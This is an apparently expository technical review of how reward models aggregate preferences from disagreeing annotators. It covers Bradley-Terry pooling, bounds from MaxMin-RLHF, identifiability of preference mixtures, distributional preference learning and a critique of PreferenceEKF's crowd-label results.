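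The proof assumes that people never waver. Wavering carries some information about the strength of preferences, since people choose more consistently when they care more, but not enough to determine average utility. If the students in the college example follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those with low incomes choose the answer about the grant almost every time and the others choose it 27% of the time, which makes 42% overall. A population in which everyone slightly prefers other content, by 0.34, also produces 42%. The average utility of mentioning the grant is 1.2 in the first population and −0.34 in the second. Choices barely distinguish between strong preferences because a choice probability cannot exceed 100%, so a student who gains 10 from the information chooses almost exactly like one who gains 5.

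These results concern anonymous comparisons. Several answers from the same person carry more information, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many answers per person are enough to recover the average.

### The distance from each group's own reward

The Borda theorem describes the order of the rewards. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how far the pooled reward lies from the reward that a group would have produced by itself:

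‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D)

The terms are as follows.

- φ* holds the parameters of the pooled reward and φ_u those of group u's own reward. The bound assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and these parameters are the weights.
- η_u is the group's share of the labels.
- D is an upper limit on the length of a response's feature vector.
- ε measures how unusual the group is. It starts from the total variation distance between two groups, which for a single pair is the difference between the shares choosing the first option. ε is the distance from group u to a reference group j, minus the largest distance from any other group to j. With only two groups, it is the distance between them.

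For a single pair in the 60/40 example, the majority always chooses the longer answer and the minority never does, so ε is 1. The pooled prediction of 60% is 60 percentage points from the minority's behaviour and 40 from the majority's, and each gap equals ε(1 − η_u) for that group. Changing the weights by one unit can move a predicted probability by at most 4D, so the pooled weights must differ from the minority's by at least 0.6/(4D) to produce an error of 0.6.

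The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive, but it is a poor estimate of the actual gap. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1, 0 and −1 for the detailed, medium and concise answers, so that D is 1. Let the majority's weight be 3 and the minority's −3, so that people's choices are slightly inconsistent. The pooled weight is then about 0.26, which is 3.26 from the minority's, but the bound guarantees a gap of only about 0.15. The proof also assumes that the pooled model reproduces the mixture of choices exactly. It generally cannot do this with more than one pair of answers, as the predictions of 57% and 63% show.

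### A test with simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on preferences from two groups, mixed in different proportions. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The table shows the share of each group's test choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The last column is an average calculated from the other two, weighted by each group's share of the users.

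| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices appears as soon as one group is twice the size of the other. By 10:1, the model predicts those choices less accurately than chance. Yet a developer who tested it on data with the same mix as the training set would see 69% accuracy at 10:1, the same as at 1:1, and might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

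At a 1:1 ratio, the model does fairly well for both groups. If the groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, the model's accuracies for them would add up to 100%, so it could not do well for both. The groups must therefore share some preferences, or the pairs they judged must have differed. The simulated groups are more uniform than a real crowd because every member of a group followed the same one-line instruction.

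The researchers then trained policies on these rewards and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the starting model's on 50 prompts. For the group that wanted expert-level answers, the trained policy won 52% of comparisons at 1:1 and between 44% and 48% at the unequal ratios. Training may have left the minority worse off, though 50 prompts are too few to be confident of such a small difference.

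Pooling labels based on different criteria has a similar effect to pooling labels from different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

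### Whether alignment is impossible

Chakraborty and colleagues derive a second bound, on how much a group loses when it gets the policy trained on the pooled reward instead of the policy that is best for that group. They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. (Their proof drops a square along the way. The bound should contain ε²(1 − η_u)², which is smaller but still positive.)

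Learning more rewards would not solve the problem for a single policy, although the word "impossibility" suggests that it would. Under the usual objective, each group has one best policy. If those policies differ, no single policy can match them all, even if the designers know every group's reward perfectly. In the length example, with weights of 3 and −3, any reward that a policy gains from one group it loses from the other, so it can never give both groups more than zero. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning several rewards does not by itself settle what one model should do, and they propose a rule that protects the worst-off group.

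Learning a separate reward for each group lets designers see where the groups disagree and choose how to resolve the conflict. If the system can tell which group a user belongs to, it can follow that group's reward instead of a compromise.

Pooling labels can lose one group's preference even when it is compatible with the other group's. In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from labels of which 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, whereas a model trained with separate rewards wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The loss was therefore avoidable, which it is not when one group wants long answers and the other wants short ones.

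### When one model is adequate

A single reward model is adequate when annotators share preferences and make independent errors that affect every option alike. Pooling their labels then ranks the options correctly, and more labels reduce the effect of the errors. Judging whether a sum is correct is probably close to this case.

Mild differences in strength also do little harm. If half the annotators have a reward gap of 0.5 between two options and the other half have a gap of 1.5, the average is 1, and fitting one model to their pooled choices gives 0.94. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight over that range, so averaging the choices is almost the same as averaging the rewards. But if 60% of annotators have a gap of 3 and 40% have a gap of −3, the average is 0.6 and the fit gives 0.37.

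*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst case by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. If everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 in reward units, and no penalty ties the policy to its starting model, distortion from a pooled reward is at most 1.17. If utilities can reach 5, the limit rises to 6.4. Part of this loss comes from the data, because with one comparison per user and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5.

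The penalty can make matters much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case roughly like this one, in which 97% of people value an essay at 5, a list at 1 and a table at 0, while the other 3% value a table at 5 and the other two at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data involves an essay. The list beats the essay 3.2% of the time and the table beats it 3.6% of the time, so the fit ranks the table above the list, although 71% of people would choose the list over the table. If the starting model almost never writes essays and the penalty keeps it that way, training pushes it towards tables.

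Disagreement is also not a problem when the prompt reveals its cause. In Anthropic's original data, most prompts labelled for harmlessness were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and most labelled for helpfulness were innocent requests, so reward models could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues had to relabel half the data with GPT-3.5 to hide the criterion.

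Finally, one model may be enough if the designers want an average and specify which one. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximise average reward, because other ways of combining people's rewards can give different answers for reward functions that explain the same choices equally well. Pooled labels do not generally give that average, but they do give a ranking by how often each option beats the alternatives in the data. The pooled reward is the right choice for a designer who wants exactly that ranking.

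## What data can tell several people from one noisy person

Preference labels may not show whether a pooled reward comes from groups that disagree or from one noisy person. In the earlier example of three answers of different lengths, suppose the two groups are equal in size. Half the annotators rank detailed over medium over concise, and the other half rank them in reverse, so every pair splits 50/50. A single person with no preference, choosing at random, also splits every pair 50/50. If each record holds only the two options and the choice, the two cases cannot be told apart, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

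Inconsistency in individual people's choices does not help distinguish two opposed groups from one noisy person. If one group has a reward gap of d on some pair and the other has a gap of −d, their Bradley-Terry choice probabilities add up to 100%, so the average is 50% whatever the size of d.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a version of this for any question with two options. They describe the answers with three numbers:

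- μ is the average direction of preference. It runs from −1, when everyone chooses the second option, to 1, when everyone chooses the first.
- τ is lasting disagreement, the variance across people of each person's own average answer.
- α is the share of responses in which the person has no preference and tosses a mental coin because the form demands a choice.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ, because the share choosing the first option is (1 + μ)/2. The other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

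α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When labels split 50/50, μ is 0, and the labels could come from one person who wavers (τ = 0, α = 0), from two camps that never waver (τ = 1, α = 0), or from people who don't care (τ = 0, α = 1). A designer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

Unequal groups produce choices that differ slightly from those of a single Bradley-Terry person. In the 60/40 population, the longer answer wins 60% of the time in every pair, while the best-fitting Bradley-Terry person would choose it 57%, 57% and 63% of the time. A standard test of fit at the 5% level needs about 600 answers per pair, or 1,800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the test rules out only the Bradley-Terry formula, because one person who prefers longer answers but hits the wrong button 40%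 of the time would also choose the longer answer 60% of the time in every pair.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if two groups each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlimited anonymous comparisons among five or more options determine both groups' rewards and each group's share of the population. The exceptions are special cases that a randomly chosen population has zero probability of falling into. Counting suggests why the number is five. Five options make ten pairs, which give ten observed choice shares, enough to cover the nine unknowns (four reward gaps for each group and one population share). Four options give only six choice shares for seven unknowns.

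Two equal groups with opposite preferences are one of the special cases, and populations close to that case are nearly as hard to recover. The evidence for separate groups also consists of small departures from what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for one person, so a slightly wrong assumption about how inconsistently people choose could lead an analysis to find groups that don't exist or miss groups that do. Preference datasets also rarely have many people compare the same five responses in every combination.

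### Two answers from the same person

Linking answers from the same person works much better. Each annotator compares two pairs, detailed against medium and medium against concise, and the dataset records who gave each answer. In the 60/40 population, everyone picks either the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times. The single Bradley-Terry person picks the longer answer 57% of the time on each question, so the two answers match with probability 0.57² + 0.43², or about 51%. The chance of ten matches in ten such pairs of answers is about 0.1%. For the person who hits the wrong button, the chance of a match is 52%. Twenty linked answers are therefore more informative than 1,800 anonymous ones.

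Real members of a group also sometimes answer against their own preference. If each member follows their preference 95% of the time, their two answers match about 90% of the time. The probability of at least ten matches among a dozen people is then about 90%, compared with 2% for the single noisy person.

Saravanan and colleagues put the same question to a person twice. If the answers count as 1 and −1, τ equals the covariance between a person's first and second answers. It follows that

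(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

The table applies this to three populations that anonymous labels could not distinguish.

| Population | Choose the first option | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose it, 40% never do | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Half choose it 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 48% | 30% | 0.36 |
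| Everyone chooses it 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0 |

The formula assumes that people have forgotten their first answers, because otherwise noise can look like a firm preference. τ also includes every lasting difference between people, such as a persistent misreading of the instructions. Separating hidden ties from wavering requires a "no preference" option on the form, which reveals α directly.

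The evidence for the method so far consists of theorems and simulations built to match them. In the simulations, each case lies at least 0.13 from the threshold that separates low τ from high. For one such question, the theoretical bound guarantees a correct classification with 95% probability if about 9,000 people each answer it twice. The simulations used at most 64 repeats per question, so the bound is very conservative, but a real project would still do better to average over many questions than to classify each one.

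Shirali and colleagues found a way to avoid asking anyone the same question twice. They first prove that no method that works by minimising an average loss over the data points can learn from anonymous labels how much people's reward gaps vary. They then suppose that labels come in pairs, with the same person answering any two questions. A neural network can learn from these pairs how likely someone is to make a given pair of choices. Entering the same question as both members of a pair gives an estimate of how often people would repeat their answers. For the 60/40 population, the network should return 0.6 as the probability of choosing the longer answer both times. If each person's answers were independent, the probability would be 0.6² = 0.36, so the excess of 0.24 measures the lasting disagreement between people. The method's weakness is that the network has to generalise from pairs of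 different questions to pairs of identical ones.

Lasting disagreement between people doesn't prove that their preferences have several modes. For example, half of one population might choose the first option on a question 79% of the time and the other half 21% of the time. In a second population, people's probabilities of choosing it might be spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two answers from the same person match 67% of the time in both populations, and a third answer doesn't distinguish the populations either. Even with four answers per person, all four match for 39% of people in the first population and 40% in the second. Asking people many different questions reveals groups better than repeating one question more times.

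### What a ranking adds

A ranking links several comparisons, even if the data doesn't record who made them. When an annotator ranks a detailed response first, a medium one second and a concise one last, the ranking gives three comparisons from the same person in the same frame of mind. Rankings suit the timid driver who sometimes drives aggressively, since each ranking reflects one mood and need not match the next.

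The usual model for rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, extends Bradley-Terry. The annotator first picks a favourite from all K options, choosing option a with probability

exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r) over the options still available)

The annotator then picks a favourite from the remaining options by the same rule, and repeats this until every option is ranked. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

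*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) gives three results on when complete rankings of K options determine the rewards and shares of M groups.

- If K is at most 2M − 1, some populations are impossible to tell apart. Two groups therefore need more than three options.
- For two groups, four or more options are always enough.
- With six or more options, rankings are enough for up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! groups, apart from rare special cases. The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so the limit is 2 groups for six options, 6 for eight and 24 for ten.

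The construction in their proof gives an example with three options where rankings can't distinguish two different populations. Everyone likes options b and c equally. In one population, about 70% of people put option a first 30% of the time, and the rest put it first 70% of the time. In the other, about 20% of people put a first 10% of the time, and the rest put it first half the time. In both populations, a comes first in 42% of rankings, second in 30% and last in 28%, and each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other.

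Published groupings can fail to meet the first condition. Zhao and colleagues point to an analysis that sorted voters in an Irish election into four blocs, based on their rankings of five candidates. Four blocs require at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the same votes equally well.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that two groups can be recovered without full rankings. Each person's ordered top three is enough, as is a combination of ordered top twos and pairwise comparisons. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot guarantee recovery, however many options there are. This is consistent with the result for five or more options, which allows exceptions.

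Myers and colleagues rely on the factorial rule to learn several rewards for a robot. A robot can produce far more behaviours than anyone could rank at once, so they extend the rule to rankings of K behaviours drawn from a larger set. Telling two groups apart takes rankings of six under the factorial rule alone, but Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of four are enough, even when the options come from a larger set. Both results assume unlimited data and annotators who follow the Plackett-Luce model.

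InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole sets of responses, so the raw data linked several comparisons to the same person. Splitting the rankings into pairs and treating each pair as a separate vote discarded those links.

### What to record, and at what price

Names and rankings are two of several things that a project can record besides the bare choice.

| Record | What it adds | Cost | Privacy |
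|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator ID | Links one person's answers | Very little | A profile that grows with every answer |
| Several people per question | Which questions divide people | A label for each extra person | Little risk without IDs |
| Repeated questions | Wavering versus lasting disagreement | A label for each repeat, and a delay | Two answers share an ID |
| Rankings | Links within one response | More effort per question | No ID needed |
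| Stated reasons | The criterion a person applied | Time to write and to read | Wording can give the author away |
| Strength ratings | Strong versus slight preferences | A click | Little risk without IDs |

An annotator ID is the easiest item to collect but carries the greatest privacy risk. Together, a person's choices about religion, politics or health can make them recognisable even under a pseudonym. The risk depends on how long the ID lasts. To detect lasting disagreement, a project could issue an ID that covers ten answers and then discard it, but learning one person's reward function takes a longer record.

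*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) observes that public datasets typically lack annotator IDs on questions that several people have answered, and suggests cost as one reason. The cost comes mostly from the extra labels.

Rankings are harder for annotators. *Modeling Preferences* (2023), a statistical study of rankings and ratings, describes rankings as coarse and mentally demanding. They also leave out how far apart the options are.

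Strength ratings supply that information. They could separate the two opposed camps from the indifferent person even without names, since each camp would mark its choice "much better" and the indifferent person would mark "slightly better" or nothing. But people use scales differently. Zhang and colleagues imagine two people who rank three films identically, but one rates them 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and the other 7, 8 and 9. Training also doesn't necessarily use strength to tell people apart. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how a successor to HelpSteer2 used the ratings to shift or weight the Bradley-Terry loss, which still fits one reward.

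Annotators' written reasons come closest to showing why they differ. If half write "too long" and half write "more thorough", those reasons largely explain the split. But people can rationalise a choice after making it, and someone has to read or classify what they write.

For a project on a small budget, a short-lived ID for each annotator and a few repeated questions are probably the most useful data to collect. Together they distinguish noise from lasting disagreement directly, without depending on a formula for how a person's answers vary.

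### Distributional preference learning

Many existing datasets have no IDs, and Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a detector for them. Their method, distributional preference learning, replaces an option's single reward with a distribution of utilities. In the simpler version the distribution is a bell curve, and a neural network outputs its mean m and standard deviation s for each option. The model treats a choice as a contest between two random draws, one from each option's curve, which the higher draw wins. When an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

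loss = −log Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, option a should win 92% of the time. If both are 2, it should win only 64% of the time.

Anonymous labels carry some information about s because a contested option does about equally well against strong and weak opponents. In a simulated test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their own number. Half the population valued options from 0.8 upwards at twice their number, and the other half valued them at zero. Option 0.9 therefore won half its comparisons against everything below 0.8, while option 0.5 beat everything below it and lost to everything between it and 0.8. The fitted model correctly gave the contested options high variance.

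For a whole dataset, the researchers compute

r² = (variance of m across options) / (variance of m across options + average of s²)

An r² near 1 means that the options explain most of the variation in utility, and a low value suggests hidden context. On Anthropic's comparisons, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two pooled. So the method detected that the pooled labels mixed two criteria, without data on which criterion applied to each label.

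A developer who had this number for only one dataset would not know what to conclude, because there would be nothing to compare it with. A second version of the method, which replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of utility levels, gave values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So 0.53 was the value for pooled criteria in one version and for a single criterion in the other.

The method also does not identify who disagrees. It draws the utilities of a and b independently and has no variable for a person, so it cannot represent that the people who like the detailed answer are the ones who dislike the concise answer. On the 60/40 population, it can reproduce the 60% shares almost perfectly by giving the detailed answer a wide curve and the other two very narrow curves with nearly equal means, but it can do equally well by giving the concise answer the wide curve instead. r² is about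 0.04 in both cases, which clearly indicates disagreement, but the choice of which answer gets the wide curve is arbitrary.

A single hesitant person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with shares of 57%, 57% and 63%, also gives an r² of about 0.04 if all three curves are equally wide. A low r² therefore shows that something besides the options affects the labels, but it may be noise.

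The variance can still make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises a response that one criterion might rate very badly. With the version that uses fixed utility levels, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer outscored the safe one from 32% to 13%, while accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%.

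### Reliability weights and minorities

Projects that do record annotator IDs often use them to give careless annotators less influence. Chhan and colleagues do this for simulated walking robots. Every annotator answers every question, and each answer is coded as 1 or −1. The algorithm computes the covariance matrix of the annotators' answers and uses the entries of its leading eigenvector as the annotators' weights. The final label for each question is the sign of the weighted vote.

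If all annotators share one preference and make independent mistakes, the accurate ones agree with one another most, and the weights reflect accuracy. The researchers simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. Weighted votes were more accurate than simple majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points.

The method assumes that most of the crowd shares one reward function. In the 60/40 population, the minority's answers are the exact opposite of the majority's, so the method gives the minority negative weights of the same size. It then counts each minority vote as a vote for the other side, which makes the crowd look unanimous. It gives weights near zero to a smaller group whose tastes are unrelated to the majority's, as it does to people who click at random. HelpSteer2 took a similar but cruder approach by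 dropping annotators who often disagreed with others.

Chhan and colleagues use the weights to look for a minority with a different goal. In a simulation with a one-legged hopping robot, 11 annotators wanted it to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. When they compared clips from early in training, their weights fell into two groups on either side of zero. In a crowd where 110 wanted running and 40 wanted jumping, a standard clustering method found the two groups without the number of groups being specified in advance. The researchers then combined the votes within each cluster, and the resulting labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. They leave open how to train the robot once both groups are known, but mention balancing the two rewards or learning a separate one for each group.

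Later in training, the minority could no longer be detected from people's answers. By then the robot had learned to run and jump together, so a clip that was better on one measure was usually better on the other, and both groups gave the same answers even though their goals had not changed.

The test also requires everyone to answer every question, which is impractical for a large dataset, and it was tried only on simulated annotators. It detects people who oppose the majority more easily than people whose tastes are just different. Repeating questions is a fairer way to check this second group than measuring agreement with the majority, because careless workers often contradict their earlier answers, while people with minority tastes mostly repeat them.

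## A single-user method tried on crowd labels

PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Biyik introduced in 2026, learns a reward from one person's answers to a few dozen questions. They also tried it on labels from a crowd, and it did badly, as did the four methods they compared it with. They suspect multi-modal preferences caused this. The labels are not enough to determine whether they are right, because there is no record of who gave each label and there are several other possible explanations.

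### How PreferenceEKF works

The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes the robot's state at one moment, such as its joint angles and speeds, and returns a reward. A clip's total reward is the sum over its 50 steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a person chooses one over the other.

For the Hopper, even this small network has about 5,000 weights. A Gaussian belief about them would need a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in any two weights are related. That matrix would have 25 million entries, so the method replaces the 5,000 weights with 200 numbers.

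1. *Warm-up.* Gradient descent trains the network on 8 labelled pairs for 420 steps, and the program saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
2. *Subspace.* A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, extracts 200 directions from the snapshots. From then on, the weights can move away from the last snapshot only along these directions.
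3. *Belief.* The distance moved along each direction starts as a Gaussian with mean zero.
4. *Question.* The program searches a pool of 150,000 pairs for the one whose answer should teach it most.
5. *Update.* An extended Kalman filter, a technique that engineers also use to track moving objects, adjusts the belief to fit the answer. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the annotator has answered 60 questions.

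The update moves the mean of the belief in proportion to how surprising the answer was:

new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The answer is 1 or 0. The gain K is larger when the belief is wide and when the prediction is close to 50%.

Suppose there is only one unknown weight, w, and the reward gap between clips a and b is 4w. The belief about w starts with mean 0 and variance 0.07, so the predicted probability of a is 50%. With Zhou and Biyik's noise setting, K is 0.5. If the annotator picks a, the mean rises to 0.25 and the variance halves to 0.035. If the next answer to the same question is b, the mean falls back to about 0.03 and the variance shrinks to 0.027. (The full method repeats the calculation five times per answer, which changes these numbers somewhat.) After two contradictory answers, the belief is narrower than at the start and centred near indifference.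 That belief is reasonable if one person wavered, but it is wrong about both annotators if Ruth gave the first answer and Omar the second.

To choose a question, the program samples 100 networks from the belief and computes each pair's expected information gain:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose half the sampled networks give a 95% chance of a, and the other half give 5%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If every network predicts 50%, the gain is zero, because the answer would be 50/50 whichever network was right.

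### Results with synthetic labels

Zhou and Biyik's main test used 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for simulated robots. In these tasks, a robot runs, a robotic hand twirls a pen, or an agent finds its way through a maze. A program supplied the labels. It usually picked the clip with the higher total of the task's programmed reward, but with enough randomness that 5% to 15% of the labels were wrong.

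They compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty about a network:

- an ensemble of five separately trained networks;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network;
- a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior over the last layer's weights without assuming that it has any particular shape.

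PreferenceEKF clearly beat the first three over the 60 questions and did about as well as MCMC. It took 12 minutes, while MCMC took 13 hours. In one set of runs, its final held-out log-likelihood was between −0.22 and −0.29, equivalent to giving the actual label a probability of 75% to 80%. Dropout ended those runs between −0.61 and −0.82, around or below the −0.693 that guessing would score, even though all the labels followed one reward function.

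Choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and MCMC, but not dropout. For PreferenceEKF itself, the improvement over random questions was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

### The crowd test

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the program's labels with human labels that Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Uni-RLHF*, a platform and set of benchmarks for learning from human feedback. Over 12 tasks, with five runs of each, no method reached a good held-out log-likelihood or did better with active questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik write that the crowd is the likely cause, because its preferences may have several modes that the methods struggle to capture.

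They do not test this explanation. Doing so would require, for example, comparing annotators with one another or fitting a model with two groups.

The failure of active learning is weaker evidence than it seems. Only three of the five methods lost an advantage, since the other two had not gained significantly from active questions on the synthetic labels either. The crowd-label test also had five runs per task, compared with 12 in the synthetic test, which makes a small advantage harder to detect. The tasks probably changed too, since Yuan and colleagues' list of comparison data does not include the mazes from the synthetic test.

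MCMC also did poorly, even though it does not assume a single peak, which suggests that the Gaussian belief is not the main problem.

### How the crowd labels were made

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked in robotics or reinforcement learning, to compare pairs of videos. For each pair, annotators chose the left video, the right one or "equal". The videos for the robot tasks were three to four seconds long. The dataset has 2,000 comparisons for each task.

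Annotators judged the videos by set rules, not personal taste. For the two-legged Walker, the instructions set the goal of moving as far right as possible while using little energy. Annotators were to prefer a robot that was walking normally over one that was about to fall or walking abnormally, even if the second had gone further. If both walked normally, they were to prefer the one that travelled further. If both were about to fall or walking abnormally, they were to prefer the one that stayed upright longer or went further. They could answer "equal" if these rules did not decide between the two.

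They also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. Together, the examples and the filter raised agreement with the experts to 98% on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction.

The dataset stores each comparison as two clips and a choice, without identifying the annotator, and Yuan and colleagues report no repeat labels on the same pair. So nobody can check whether an annotator was consistent, or whether two annotators would have disagreed. The covariance method that Chhan and colleagues use to find minority groups cannot work on these labels, because it requires a record of who gave each answer.

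This procedure makes multi-modal preferences less likely than in most crowds. All the annotators applied the same written rules, and anyone who consistently preferred a different way of walking would have failed the checks. Annotators could still split into groups where the rules are vague. One might treat a slight limp as abnormal walking, while another ignored it and looked only at the distance.

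### Other explanations for the poor scores

Careless labels are the obvious alternative explanation. The filter should have removed many of them, but the 98% agreement comes from a task with unusually clear rules, such as preferring a car that finishes over one that doesn't. Judging which of two pens is closer to its target angle may be harder. The amounts of carelessness and difference in taste in Uni-RLHF's labels are unknown, but researchers can vary the two separately in a simulation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives each scripted user different weights for three criteria, then uses a separate noise process to alter 16% or 28% of the labels.

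Another possibility is that people judged things the reward model could not represent. The Walker's instructions mention energy, which depends on how hard the motors push, but PreferenceEKF's reward model receives only the robot's state, not its actions. For the pen task, the instructions favour a clip in which the pen *ends up* at the right angle. A model that adds up rewards over the whole clip may instead favour one in which the pen stays fairly close to that angle but never reaches it. The annotators also watched 200 steps of the running robots, whereas Zhou and Biyik normally use 50-step clips and do not mention a different length for the crowd test. If they shortened the crowd-labelled clips, some labels may depend on a fall that is missing from the model's input.

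The synthetic labels had none of these problems, because they came from a sum of rewards that the network could learn. Human labels can differ greatly from such a sum even without a crowd. Yuan and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2023) collected small batches of human labels for running and pen tasks and found that they often disagreed with synthetic labels. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the human labels came from domain experts who had specific criteria to follow.

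Ties may also have lowered the scores. PreferenceEKF's data format requires every comparison to have a winner, and Zhou and Biyik do not explain how they handled answers of "equal". If they dropped these answers, ties did not lower the scores. If they gave each tie an arbitrary winner, even a perfect model could score no better than −0.693 on those pairs. If 20% of pairs were ties and the model scored −0.25 on the rest, its average would be −0.34.

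The methods may also have needed more data. Each learned from 68 labels, including the warm-up, out of the 2,000 available per task. That was enough to learn a programmed reward that mostly measures forward speed, but rules with several exceptions could require more labels.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the labels contain a usable signal. They report that a single reward model predicted the labels with high accuracy on four running tasks, but their figures show accuracy during training, which may partly reflect memorisation. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, one standard method averaged 73.3 across nine running tasks with crowd labels and 73.7 with synthetic labels, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. This is evidence against widespread carelessness, but weaker evidence against a minority with different preferences, because a policy trained on pooled labels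 can work well for the majority without reflecting anyone else's preferences.

Active questions also helped in their experiments. With 100 newly collected crowd labels, choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagreed raised the policy's score from 43 to 63 on a Hopper task and from 47 to 64 in a maze. These results cover only two tasks with three runs each, and a policy's score is a different measure from log-likelihood. In Zhou and Biyik's synthetic tests, reward models with quite different log-likelihoods led to policies of similar quality.

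Finally, the scores may have been poor because good scores were impossible. If people split 70/30 on a pair, the best prediction is 70%, and its expected log-likelihood is

0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.611

which is only slightly better than guessing. The table gives the best possible score for several splits, along with the score of an overconfident model that always gives the majority's choice a 90% probability.

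| Split of the labels | Best possible score | Score when predicting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | −0.199 | −0.215 |
| 90/10 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| 80/20 | −0.500 | −0.545 |
| 70/30 | −0.611 | −0.765 |
| 60/40 | −0.673 | −0.984 |

A model can therefore pick the majority's choice every time and still score worse than guessing. Overconfidence is a risk for PreferenceEKF, whose noise setting assumes that about 7% of labels are wrong. Zhou and Biyik found that the method is sensitive to this setting and that, when the value is too low, the score rises for a few questions and then steadily falls.

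The best possible score is the same whether a 70/30 split comes from two groups or from one inconsistent person. The data has only one label per pair, so we can't estimate the splits or tell whether the methods failed to learn the crowd's preferences or came close to the best possible score.

### Why a particle filter would not find the groups

The particle filter that Zhou and Biyik suggest for crowds represents a belief as a large set of weighted guesses. If the model allows only one reward function, the filter cannot find the groups, because the belief may not have a second peak to follow.

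This is easiest to prove for a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let w be the list of weights, with a Gaussian prior of variance s², and let d_i be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. With the Bradley-Terry likelihood,

log posterior = constant − |w|²/(2s²) − Σ log(1 + exp(−w·d_i))

The prior's term is a dome with a single peak. Each comparison adds a curve that never bends upwards, because its second derivative with respect to the reward gap is −p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. Adding such curves to a dome gives another dome. The posterior therefore has exactly one peak whatever the labels are, though contradictory labels can move it.

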